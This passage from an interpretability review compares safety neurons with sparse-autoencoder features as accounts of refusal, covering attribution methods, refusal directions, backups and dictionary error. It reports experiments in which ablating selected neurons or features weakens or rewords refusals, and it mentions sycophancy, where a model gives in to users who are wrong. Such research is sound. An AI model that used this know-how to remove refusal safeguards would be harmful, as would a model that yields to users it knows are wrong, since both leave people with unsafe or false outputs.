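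Using the MLP's hidden activations as the neurons, instead of the coordinates of its output, made the circuits about 100 times smaller for similar scores. This removed most of the gap between neurons and features, but neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits.

Changing the attribution method closed the rest. Arora and colleagues had first used integrated gradients, the kind of gradient averaging that Yeo and colleagues applied to refusal features. They then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one gradient calculation. It runs the model normally, but when calculating gradients it treats the attention pattern, the normalisation scale and part of each neuron's nonlinearity as constants. If s is the constant part, a gated neuron's activation becomes

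a = s (w_gate · x)(w_up · x)

Multiplying the gradient of a by the input x gives 2a, because each bracket contributes a. RelP therefore halves the gradient so that the contributions add up to the activation a.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. A neuron used at two positions counts twice toward the 200. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons also performed similarly to features, and a wider SAE made little difference in the 2B model.

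Arora and colleagues let the feature circuits include the reconstruction error as a unit if it ranked highly enough, so a feature circuit could score well partly because of activity that none of its features explains. The neuron circuits look less simple once one counts their connections. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

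### Similar steps in circuits of neurons and features

Two circuits can have equal scores but reach the answer by different steps. Arora and colleagues studied these steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with large effects, then selected 23 by hand because their automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These formed six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found in a different model with cross-layer transcoders.

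Interventions supported most of these labels. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state, and the "state" group was the only one whose suppression did not change the top answer. Across the 50 questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron usually switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

The match is still weaker than it looks. The researchers already knew the six categories when they picked 23 of the 257 neurons, so choosing other neurons might have led to a different set of steps. The features also came from another model, so no experiment could test whether they depend on these neurons.

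Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and transcoder features within one model by building attribution graphs from each. These graphs show how units influence one another and the output on a given prompt. Many features had a counterpart among the neurons in the same layer, with similar connections and similar effects on the output. These neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the graph units in the last third of the layers for every transcoder but one. In early layers they made up at most a third. If refusal follows the same pattern, the two methods should agree better on the late steps that produce a refusal than on the early steps that detect a harmful request.

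### Whether a circuit belongs to one behaviour

A circuit can be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, containing the top 10 per cent of units, and defined the task's circuit S as the units that appeared in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit C_i that S covers:

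reuse = average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

For specificity, they measured how far accuracy on a task fell when they ablated its own circuit, and subtracted the average fall when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. They compared three kinds of unit in Gemma 2 2B:

| | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | 9% on average | 17% on average |
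| Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Units in the task's circuit | Tens | 2,242 on average | 226 on average |

Neurons and features behaved similarly. Their specificity gaps differed by at most 8 points on any task, and neither kind of circuit was specific to logic or to identifying the right name in a sentence. Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons.

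Much of the tenfold difference in size comes from how Li and Subramani selected units, so it conflicts less than it seems to with Arora and colleagues' finding that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits. For neurons, Li and Subramani kept 10 per cent of all 239,616 in the model, or about 24,000 per example. For features, they kept 10 per cent of those whose activation differed between the original prompt and an altered version, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The feature circuits were therefore already about 8 to 22 times smaller before they looked for units that recur.

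Across five models, ablating circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLPs usually did more damage than ablating random units, but ablating another task's circuit was often just as harmful. This matters for research on refusal because most studies of safety neurons use random units as their control. A larger effect than this control shows that the selected neurons matter, but not that they are specific to refusal. A better control would also ablate circuits for unrelated tasks and measure how much refusal changes.

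On the name task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating the top features for each example made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary. A fixed list of safety neurons or features could similarly capture what harmful requests have in common and miss what the model uses to judge a particular one. But refusals might be more consistent than the answers in these tasks, since many begin with the same few words.

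### The argument from a shared direction

No such comparison exists for refusal, but the refusal direction suggests an argument that neurons and features describe the same mechanism:

1. Refusal passes through a direction r in the residual stream.
2. Safety neurons write along r.
3. Safety features decompose r into parts.
4. Therefore, the neurons and the features describe one mechanism.

Arditi and colleagues' experiments support the opening premise, although later work found several directions that control refusal. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, examined what happens after a direction enters the residual stream. They derived three refusal vectors, one by averaging and two by training. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their effects passed through nearly the same circuits. Any two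 circuits shared at least about 90 per cent of the smaller circuit's connections, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others.

Different directions can therefore lead to refusal through the same later steps. However, Cheng and colleagues traced connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, and Li and Subramani found heavy overlap at that level even between unrelated tasks. Random circuits performed badly, but Cheng and colleagues did not compare refusal with any other behaviour, so some of the shared connections may be ones the model uses for almost everything.

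### How much of the effect passes through attention

Cheng and colleagues also measured which parts of the model respond to the refusal vector. An attention head's scores determine which earlier tokens it reads from, and its values determine what information it copies from them. In three models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the researchers added or subtracted the vector while preventing it from affecting one part of this process at a time.

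| Effect that the researchers blocked | Average loss of the vector's effect on refusal |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention scores | 9% |
| All changes to attention values | 64% |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45% |

The vector's effect therefore depends on changing what attention copies, and hardly at all on changing where the model attends. The last two rows give the fairest comparison between attention and MLPs, because both exclude effects that arrive through other parts of the model. On average the two are almost equal, but the balance varied widely, with the loss from blocking the MLPs ranging from 23 to 76 per cent depending on the model and on whether the vector was inducing or preventing refusal.

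These results show how later layers respond to a direction that the experimenters supplied, but not which units produce it when the model refuses without intervention. They also show that even an accurate list of neurons would leave out much of what happens between the direction and the response.

### Neurons that write along the direction

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, selected safety neurons by how strongly they write along a refusal direction. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differed in a word or so, one harmful and one harmless, and recorded the residual stream while six chat models responded. At each layer, the refusal direction d was the average activation during responses to the harmful prompts minus the average during responses to the harmless ones. A neuron's score was its average contribution along d while the model responded to harmful prompts:

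c_i = average of a_i (w_down,i · d)

The top-scoring neurons were the safety neurons. Chu and colleagues applied the same formula to the outputs of attention heads and called the top-scoring heads refusal heads. They also identified detection heads, which attend more to the word that makes a prompt harmful.

Ablating the safety neurons sharply reduced the refusal heads' contribution along d, while ablating random neurons had little effect. Chu and colleagues infer that detection heads recognise the harmful word, safety neurons strengthen the signal, and refusal heads turn it into a response. To test the link between detection and refusal heads, they swapped the detection heads' outputs between harmful and harmless prompts. In five of the six models, giving the harmful prompt the harmless outputs closed 20 to 35 per cent of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and the reverse swap closed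 39 to 71 per cent. In Llama 3 8B the figures were only 0.7 and 18 per cent, so that model may rely more on another route.

The experiment supports the premise that safety neurons write along the refusal direction, but only for neurons chosen because they do. It does not show that the neurons Chen and colleagues found do too. Those neurons could affect refusal by writing along other directions that later layers convert into a refusal signal.

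The evidence that the neurons matter is also partly circular, because Chu and colleagues used d both to choose the neurons and to measure the effect of ablating them. Their results on full responses avoid this problem. When they strengthened only the safety neurons' output, all six models gave more safe responses to prompts designed to get around refusal.

In addition, d may not be the same direction that Arditi and colleagues studied, because Chu and colleagues compared activations on the responses instead of the instructions. A neuron that helps the model write apologetically could score highly on their measure even if the decision to refuse came earlier.

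Attention heads also write along d, so the neurons supply only part of the signal. Chu and colleagues do not report how much each contributes. The split would be hard to interpret anyway, because some of what the refusal heads write depends on earlier safety neurons.

Writing along d is not unique to refusals, either. The refusal heads' contribution on ordinary harmless prompts was 63 per cent of their contribution on harmful ones in Llama 2 7B Chat, and 27 per cent in Qwen3 4B. Chu and colleagues ran this check on heads but not on neurons.

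### Features that decompose the direction

An SAE feature can align with the refusal direction without being a meaningful part of it. Of the features Kazei found close to such a direction, only the "As" feature had a clear causal effect. The same search on the opposite side, for features that predict a wrong answer, found mostly cues about topic and phrasing. The direction was useful for contrasting the two outcomes, but the SAE dictionary did not split it into a separate set of features for each.

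In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) test this more directly. They ranked SAE features by the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors and a refusal direction, then compared ablating the top features with moving activations along that direction. If the features were a clean decomposition of the direction, ablating them should affect refusal about as much as an equally large change along it.

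In Gemma 2 9B, at every size of change tested, moving activations along the direction altered refusal more than ablating the features in the same layer did, by up to 29 percentage points. This was still true after Luo and colleagues projected the direction onto the space spanned by the selected features' decoder vectors. The space therefore contained the relevant signal, but the features did not isolate it. Ablating a feature removes everything it contributes on a given prompt, including the part unrelated to refusal.

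In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, changing the features had a larger effect than changing the direction, but in those tests Luo and colleagues spread the change along the direction over all layers. The features also appeared to have a larger effect in the 9B model under that comparison, but the direction had the larger effect when both interventions acted on the same layer.

Swain and Dutta's results in Qwen3 8B show that some features that matter for refusal also fall outside the decomposition. Joad and colleagues describe their SAE analysis as a decomposition of refusal directions, but they select features by firing rate, which doesn't require the features to lie close to a refusal direction.

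### Why a shared direction does not establish a shared mechanism

Even if safety neurons write along the refusal direction and safety features decompose it, the conclusion does not follow. One reason is that a vector has many decompositions. For example,

(2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (1, 3) + (1, −3)

Suppose the first pair of vectors comes from two neurons and the second pair from two features. Each vector contributes 1 along the direction (1, 0), and the two pairs have the same total. But the vectors also have components along the other axis, and the features' components are three times as large as the neurons'. If only one unit of each pair is active on another prompt, the neuron and the feature will have different effects on later layers. SAEs leave the choice of decomposition especially open because they have many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The Gemma 2 2B dictionaries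 that Li and Subramani used have about 16,000 features for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions.

Safety neurons and features can also differ because attention heads write part of what a feature represents. Suppose that on a harmful request the residual stream has a component of 10 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses only if this component is at least 8. Attention heads supply 6, a set of safety neurons supplies 3, and other units supply 1. An SAE represents the whole component with one feature. Ablating the neurons lowers the total to 7, while ablating the feature lowers it to 0. Both ablations prevent the refusal, and both the neurons and the feature are aligned with the refusal direction, but the neurons supply less than a third of what the feature represents.

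The most serious difficulty is that researchers often use a refusal direction to choose the neurons and features. Chu et al. chose neurons by their contribution along such a direction, while Yeo et al. and Luo et al. chose features by how close their decoders were to one. Luo et al. say they share the direction deliberately, to compare two ways of intervening on the same target, and do not claim that the SAE discovered a safety concept independently. If neurons and features chosen this way both point towards refusal, the agreement is a result of the selection.

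A calculation shows how strong this artificial agreement can be. Suppose that someone picks n neurons and n features whose write vectors all have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c with r, but are otherwise random. A typical neuron and feature will have a cosine similarity of only about c². But when the vectors in each set are added together, their parts along r accumulate while the random parts mostly cancel. The cosine similarity between the two sums is about

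n²c² / [n²c² + n(1 − c²)]

With c = 0.2, close to the average for the features that Yeo and colleagues selected, two individual units have a similarity of about 0.04, while the sums of two sets of 100 units have a similarity of 0.81. Whole sets need to be compared because a feature may combine several neurons, but here that comparison would suggest a close match between units that share only the rule that selected them.

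The argument therefore shows only that safety neurons and safety features can both affect a signal that leads to refusal. Whether they belong to the same mechanism also depends on what produces the signal and whether one set acts through the other.

### No direct comparison on a safety behaviour

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have selected both neurons and learned features in the same model and compared them on the same prompts for a safety behaviour. The closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

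In a companion paper, *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues traced neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on variants of a prompt that sometimes leads to harmful medical advice. They grouped the neurons into 20 clusters and used interventions to find the most influential clusters. Refusals tended to be more common on prompts where one cluster had more influence, and less common where another did. This is a neuron-level account of a safety behaviour, found without using a refusal direction to select the neurons, but there is no equivalent feature-level account.

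| Study | Model | Neurons | Learned features | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | Subject–verb agreement |
| Li and Subramani | Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes | Six tasks unrelated to safety |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | Addition |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | Gemma 3 27B | Yes | No | Distress |
| *ADAG* | Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | No | Harmful medical advice |
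| Chu and colleagues | Six chat models | Yes | No | Refusal |
| Luo and colleagues | Three Gemma 2 models, Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | Refusal |
| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes | Refusal |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the closest to a common test case because researchers have studied both its safety neurons and its safety features. But the neurons in *ADAG* come from variants of a single medical prompt, while Yeo and colleagues' features come from a broad range of harmful requests. If the two sets had different effects, either the kind of unit or the choice of prompts could be the cause.

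## What a disagreement between the two methods can mean

Suppose a researcher ran both searches on one chat model with the same prompts, and the neurons and features affected refusal differently. One method might have found the real mechanism while the other missed it. The two methods might also have measured different behaviours, found different parts of a redundant system, or described one mechanism in units that do not match. These explanations predict different results in further experiments, and more than one can be true of the same model.

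### Wording, refusal and the recognition of harm

A set of neurons can control something narrower than its label suggests. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for neurons that affect the first word of a response. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers measured how close the model was to refusing by

F = average logit of words such as "Sorry" − average logit of words such as "Sure"

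They then ran the model on harmful prompts and on altered versions in which it was less able to recognise the harmful keywords. A neuron's importance is

I_i = c_i · Δa_i

where Δa_i is the change in the neuron's activation between the two versions, and c_i is the direct effect of its write vector on F.

Liu and colleagues selected the 50 highest-scoring of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 neurons. All 50 were in the last seven layers. Ablating them lowered F by 64 per cent on the 16 prompts used in the search and by 57 per cent on 200 others, while ablating 50 random neurons changed F by 0.2 per cent. By this measure, the 50 neurons account for more than half of the refusal signal.

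In the complete responses to 520 harmful prompts, however, ablation changed the format in 80 per cent of cases but produced only three responses that the researchers classified as compliance, all with disclaimers. The most common change, in 57 per cent of cases, was from a stock refusal ("I'm unable to assist with that request") to a warning that the act is illegal and unethical. The warnings persisted even when the researchers ablated 500 neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control which refusal the model gives, not whether it refuses. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because another 18 per cent of responses became hard to classify, and some of those began as the requested article or story before changing course.

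Which neurons a search finds also depends on the topic of the prompts. When the researchers repeated the search with prompts about suicide, a third of the neurons were different, and the most important neuron from the general search was not in the top 500. Ablating the general set made 7 of 17 responses about suicide firmer. A feature search that used other topics, or judged complete responses, could therefore find a set that doesn't match these 50 neurons, even if neither search is wrong.

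Recognising that a request is harmful is also different from refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived a harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the user's instruction, and a refusal direction from those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This test is imperfect because "No" is also a typical way to refuse, so the refusal direction might make that answer more likely whether or not the model represents the request as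 harmful.

Other studies also support the separation. *HARC* (2026) reports that the angle between the two directions varies with depth and, in Llama 3.1 8B, is widest in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that, in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, the difference between refused and answered requests along the harm direction peaks at layer 9 and is weak even there. The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal is nearly orthogonal to that direction at every layer (cosine at most 0.10) and is largest in the late layers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a third ability, producing harmful content. Removing the weights most involved in it left models largely able to detect and explain harm, and made them refuse more often.

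Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested which information OLMo-3 7B uses to decide whether to refuse. The experiment swapped parts of the model's representation of moral content between the requests in each of 42 matched pairs. Swapping larger parts changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. Roughly three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. A feature for wrongdoing in general could therefore be accurate and causally important for moral judgement, yet have little effect on refusal.

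If the methods disagree because they measured different behaviours, the disagreement should shrink when both use the same measure. Researchers can check this by recording, for each set of neurons or features, the model's answer to a question about harm, the opening words of its response, and whether the complete response helps with the request.

### Backups and counterweights

Two methods can also find different parts of a redundant system. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for SAE features whose joint ablation prevents refusals. Many of the features they found (1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama) were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. Setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing, yet many of the refusals came back when the researchers ablated only the active features.

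Prakash and colleagues infer that ablating the active features allows the silent ones to switch on and take over. Their recordings partly support this. In Llama, 74 per cent of the silent features they examined became active after the ablation, but about 97 per cent of those fired on the marker that opens every text. Llama processes text from left to right, so activations at this marker cannot depend on the request. These features may support refusal in the same way for every prompt, or the ablation may have disturbed activations at an unusual position. The evidence from Gemma is better, because the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens and amplifying them made the model call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss it.

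Backups are hard to find because they do little until something else fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of that component in the intact model. They propose to measure how much a unit's effect grows once the primary units are gone:

growth of u = (effect of ablating u after removing the primary set) − (effect of ablating u alone)

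They tested this on a well-studied task in which GPT-2 Small must choose the right name to complete a sentence. Three attention heads normally supply the name, but ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads compensate. Ranking heads by growth separated these eight from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The AUC fell to 0.40 when they ablated other sets of heads that did similar damage, so the growth depended on which heads were ablated and not just on the amount of damage.

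What looks like a backup may instead have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the signal, and varied that signal gradually instead of deleting it. They describe the contribution of a later unit r as a straight line:

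E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. If the slope γ_r is negative, the unit's effect opposes that of the main neurons, and this opposition shrinks as their signal weakens. In an ablation study, this would look like compensation, although nothing new has switched on. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

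Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because they write words related to truth and falsity, so the units are not a random sample. The task also depends on a single token. The two accounts are compatible. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten attention heads one at a time in Pythia-410M both increased the contribution of backup heads and reduced other heads' suppression of the output. None of these three studies examined refusal.

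The obvious test is to ablate the neurons and features together. If they describe the same mechanism, ablating both should do little more than ablating either. If they back each other up, the joint effect should be much larger than the sum of the separate effects. But refusal rates can show the same pattern without any backup. Suppose the model refuses when a signal reaches 8, the signal is normally 10, and the neurons and features each supply 2. Removing either leaves 8, which is enough for refusal, but removing both leaves 6. To establish a backup, researchers would also have to show that the features' contribution rises when they ablate the neurons. A counterweight, unlike a dormant backup, would have an opposing effect before any ablation.

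### What the dictionary leaves out

A feature search can't find any part of the mechanism that lies in the reconstruction error. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) distinguish causal handles from complete bottlenecks. A set of features is a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour. It is a complete bottleneck only if, while those features stay fixed, no small change elsewhere in the residual stream can restore the original behaviour. The paper found that features could be effective handles without being bottlenecks, and that in its refusal experiments most of the change that restored the behaviour was in the reconstruction error.

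The bottleneck condition is very demanding because it covers changes that the model might never make by itself. A dictionary can therefore fail it even if the reconstruction error plays no part in ordinary refusals. But a failure does mean that successfully ablating features is poor evidence that the dictionary contains the whole mechanism, and that a neuron missing from the feature-based account may still matter.

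A low overall error does not rule this out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers report several different quantities as the unexplained part of an SAE, including the share of activation variance that the SAE fails to rebuild and the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes through error terms. These can differ greatly for a single behaviour. If a refusal signal makes up 1 per cent of the variance, an SAE could miss it completely and still explain the other 99 per cent.

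An SAE may represent the refusal direction poorly. Reblitz-Richardson found that this direction is among those with the least variance in OLMo-3 7B, and training an SAE to minimise squared error only weakly penalises errors along such directions. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the SAEs that Yeo and colleagues used preserved most of the refusal direction even before further training on chat data.

General-purpose dictionaries seem to miss information that a more specialised one would capture. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. On clinical text, the Gemma Scope SAEs had a larger error, which contained more linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have represented. A dictionary trained on conversations that include harmful requests might similarly recover features that one trained on web pages misses.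 There is also some evidence that SAEs lose information relevant to safety. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers based on SAE features were worse than linear probes on the original activations at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompt.

Researchers can locate the missing part by ablating the neurons and splitting the resulting change in the residual stream into two:

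Δx = Σ_j Δf_j d_j + Δε

Suppose that ablating the safety neurons lowers the component along the refusal direction by 5, with the features accounting for 1 and the dictionary's reconstruction error for 4. The features then capture only a fifth of the neurons' contribution along that direction. If applying the change in the error (Δε) alone prevents refusals and applying the change in the features alone does not, the disagreement comes from the dictionary. A better dictionary should reduce it. If the two methods had instead found sets of components that back each other up, the sets would remain different however accurately the dictionary reconstructed the activations.

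### Split and merged concepts

A dictionary can rebuild the activations well and still divide them differently from the neurons. In feature splitting, one broad concept becomes several narrow features. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general, and notes that splitting gets worse as the dictionary grows. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) observes that the missing general concept may be the one that matters to the model's behaviour.

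Suppose a neuron is active on 100 harmful prompts, and the dictionary has ten features for different kinds of harm, each active on a different ten of these prompts. No feature shares more than a tenth of the neuron's activity, but the ten together match it perfectly. Comparing the neuron with one feature at a time would wrongly suggest that the two methods disagree.

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S, which doesn't fire on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" fires instead. Let s be the direction for starting with S and t the direction for the word "short". A dictionary can represent the token with two active features, s and t, or with a single feature whose decoder is s + t. Both reconstruct the same vector,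 but the sparsity penalty favours the single feature, so the general feature no longer needs to fire on "short".

Refusal features could have gaps for the same reason. If a feature for weapons absorbed the direction for harmful requests in general, the general feature would not activate on requests about weapons, and ablating it would not affect those refusals. A neuron that responds to all harmful requests would then seem to affect more refusals than the general feature does. Features can also merge concepts that a model represents separately. For example, a dictionary may have a feature for "red triangle" but none for "red" or "triangle".

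Research on refusal offers only indirect evidence of either problem. Prakash and colleagues assigned their Llama features to categories of harm according to the prompts that activated them, and many features belonged to several categories. When three annotators chose categories from the features' descriptions and most activating texts, their majority choice matched the prompt-based assignments only 13 per cent of the time. The features may not divide harm the way people do, but the low agreement could also be due to the researchers counting any activation above zero, since a punctuation feature could then have qualified for every category.

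To detect absorption, one can train a linear probe for the general concept and look for inputs on which the probe responds strongly but the concept's feature does not. If a more specific feature is active on those inputs and its decoder direction aligns with the probe's, it has probably absorbed the concept. Absorption differs from a backup because the specific feature is active before any ablation, and from an omission because the signal is in the dictionary and summing the right features recovers it.

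### Neurons that respond without contributing

The two methods may also disagree because some of the selected neurons respond to harmful text without affecting the model's behaviour, or matter to almost everything the model does. Liu and colleagues show how easily a search can select neurons that respond without having an effect. They selected 50 neurons for each of eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Ablating the neurons for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, had large effects on the corresponding logit scores, but ablating those for the other six behaviours, which included factual recall, mathematics and the choice between English and Chinese, had none. Even with 200 neurons ablated, the model lost at most one of 16 factual answers.

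This can happen because a neuron with a small direct effect c_i can still get a high importance score if its activation changes enough. For these six behaviours, Liu and colleagues think that attention mostly determines the output and that the neurons react to the difference between prompts without controlling the output. Safety neurons chosen only by their response to harmful text could include many of this kind, and failing to match those neurons would not be a flaw in a feature set.

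Another problem is that a method may select neurons that matter to every task. Liu and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods tend to do this, while their own method selects neurons specific to a task. Their comparison does not establish this, because it measures how much each method's neurons affect refusal but not how much they affect other tasks. The results on refusal also varied by model. With ten neurons in Qwen3-4B, their method lowered the refusal score by 56 per cent and the best gradient method lowered it by 41 per cent, but gradient methods did better in both Llama models they tested.

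Their sycophancy result illustrates how a neuron's function can be broader than its label. In one test, the user challenged the small model Qwen3.5-2B after it had answered a factual question correctly, and the model gave in on 11 of 30 questions. After the researchers ablated 20 neurons, it gave in on none, although with so few questions the true rate could be as high as 10 per cent. In another test, each question contained a false claim, which the model corrected in 52 per cent of 200 questions. Ablating ten neurons lowered that rate to zero, while doubling their output raised it to 88 per cent.

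Liu and colleagues suggest that these neurons make the model reconsider whatever has just been stated. This helps when the user's claim is false and does harm when the model's own answer is right. Someone who tested only the first case might call them honesty neurons, while someone who tested only the second might call them sycophancy neurons. A feature search based on one test and a neuron search based on the other could therefore identify the same mechanism and give it opposite labels.

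Ablation distinguishes these possibilities fairly well. If a neuron merely responds to harmful text, ablating it has no effect on refusal, even after researchers have ablated the safety features. If it is a backup, ablating it would have a larger effect once those features are ablated. If it has a general function, ablating it affects refusal but also does comparable damage on unrelated tasks.

### Differences between model families

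When the neurons come from one model and the features from another, the models themselves may differ. Liu and colleagues ablated 50 neurons in each of several chat models and measured the fall in the refusal score F. It was 61 per cent in Qwen3-4B, 39 per cent in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and zero in Gemma 2 9B. They relate the differences to how much of the signal the model is still computing in its last layer:

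ratio = |last MLP's contribution to F| / |contribution already in the residual stream|

Across 13 models, this ratio accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in how much ablation affected refusal. Late neurons still have a substantial influence when the ratio is high, but earlier layers and attention have largely determined the outcome when it is low.

The zero result for Gemma 2 is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues think that neurons in earlier layers carry a refusal signal, but that attention cancels it before the response begins. However, Gemma 2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the simple version of c_i ignores this step. Liu and colleagues found that this omission makes c_i wrongly select neurons in early layers, and they derived a correction. The ranking could therefore partly explain the lack of effect. By contrast, several teams have changed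 refusal in Gemma 2 models by intervening on residual-stream features, which can include attention's output.

A model's family also doesn't reliably indicate how it will behave in these tests. Gemma 4 behaved like Gemma 2, but Gemma 3 did not. Among five Qwen models, the ratio ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 and did not rise or fall consistently with size. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how developers trained each generation, though they did not vary the training themselves.

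The number of features also differs between models. Prakash and colleagues found 2,538 in Gemma 2 2B and 110 in Llama 3.1 8B, but part of this gap comes from the search. They considered up to 200 candidates per layer in Gemma and stopped at ten in Llama, because ablating that many already made some responses incoherent. So the counts alone don't show that the mechanism is much more diffuse in Gemma.

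Comparing the relations between features works better. Prakash and colleagues used a statistical model of interactions to add a second group of features to the first. In Llama, ablating the second group switched off 12 per cent of the active features in the first group and weakened the rest by 81 per cent. In Gemma, it switched off only 3 per cent and did not weaken the others. Ablating the first group switched off the whole second group in Gemma but only 10 per cent of it in Llama. So two models can refuse the same requests through features that depend on one another in different ways.

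Different models may also base refusal on different information. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal depends mainly on harm in GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo-3 7B, but draws on broader moral content in Llama 3.1 8B. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were inconclusive. Only the OLMo experiment was a full causal test, so the contrast with Llama is tentative.

Published studies can disagree because they used different models. Researchers can check this by applying both methods to the same checkpoint. If the disagreement disappears, the models were probably the cause. If it remains, a difference between models can't explain it, and if it also recurs in other models, the cause is more likely to be the choice of neurons or features as units, or the way researchers select them.

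### What agreement can hide

Neurons and features can also match because both searches have the same flaw. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on opening words such as "I" and "Sorry", and Prakash and colleagues narrowed down features by their effect on the probability that the response begins with "I". Both teams also used prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. If their neurons and features matched in the same model, this could mean that both sets control refusal, or only that both control how a response to an AdvBench prompt begins.

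The choice of opening word strongly affects which neurons a search finds. When Liu and colleagues split their prompts in half and searched with each half, the two sets shared 47 of 50 neurons. When they kept the prompts but used a different refusal word, the overlap fell to 30 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons chosen for their effect at one position in the opening phrase barely overlapped with those chosen at the next. Ablating the set for the first word never led to compliance in 16 tests, but ablating the set for a later word usually did. Two searches that used only the first word would have given similar results without revealing the later set's effect.

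The same difficulty affects the refusal direction. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, its authors said they measured refusal by looking for typical refusal words, and accepted that their direction might produce those words without making the model decline in any deeper sense. Neurons and features that both align with such a direction could match closely because both are tied to refusal wording.

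Liu and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the measure. In one test of the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, they judged responses by the first 60 tokens and counted 12 of 14 refusals as having turned into compliance. In the larger test, which had a separate category for warnings, they counted 3 of 520. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that the smaller test counted many warnings as compliance. A feature search that used the smaller test's criterion could have confirmed its result, and both methods would then have identified as a refusal mechanism something that mostly controls how refusals are phrased.

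## How to test whether a neuron set and a feature set correspond

Researchers already have most of the tools they need to compare safety neurons with safety features in one model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends evaluating interpretability methods by choosing the model, layers and behaviour in advance, setting baselines, varying the random seeds and settings, and measuring several properties, including whether the selected units are necessary, sufficient and specific. It lists individual neurons as a possible baseline. But neurons and features can score equally well on these measures and still belong to different mechanisms, so a test of correspondence needs extra steps. In the table, a proposal is a step that combines known methods in a way no published study of safety appears to have tried.

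| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Fix one model, one set of prompts and one measure of refusal | Established practice |
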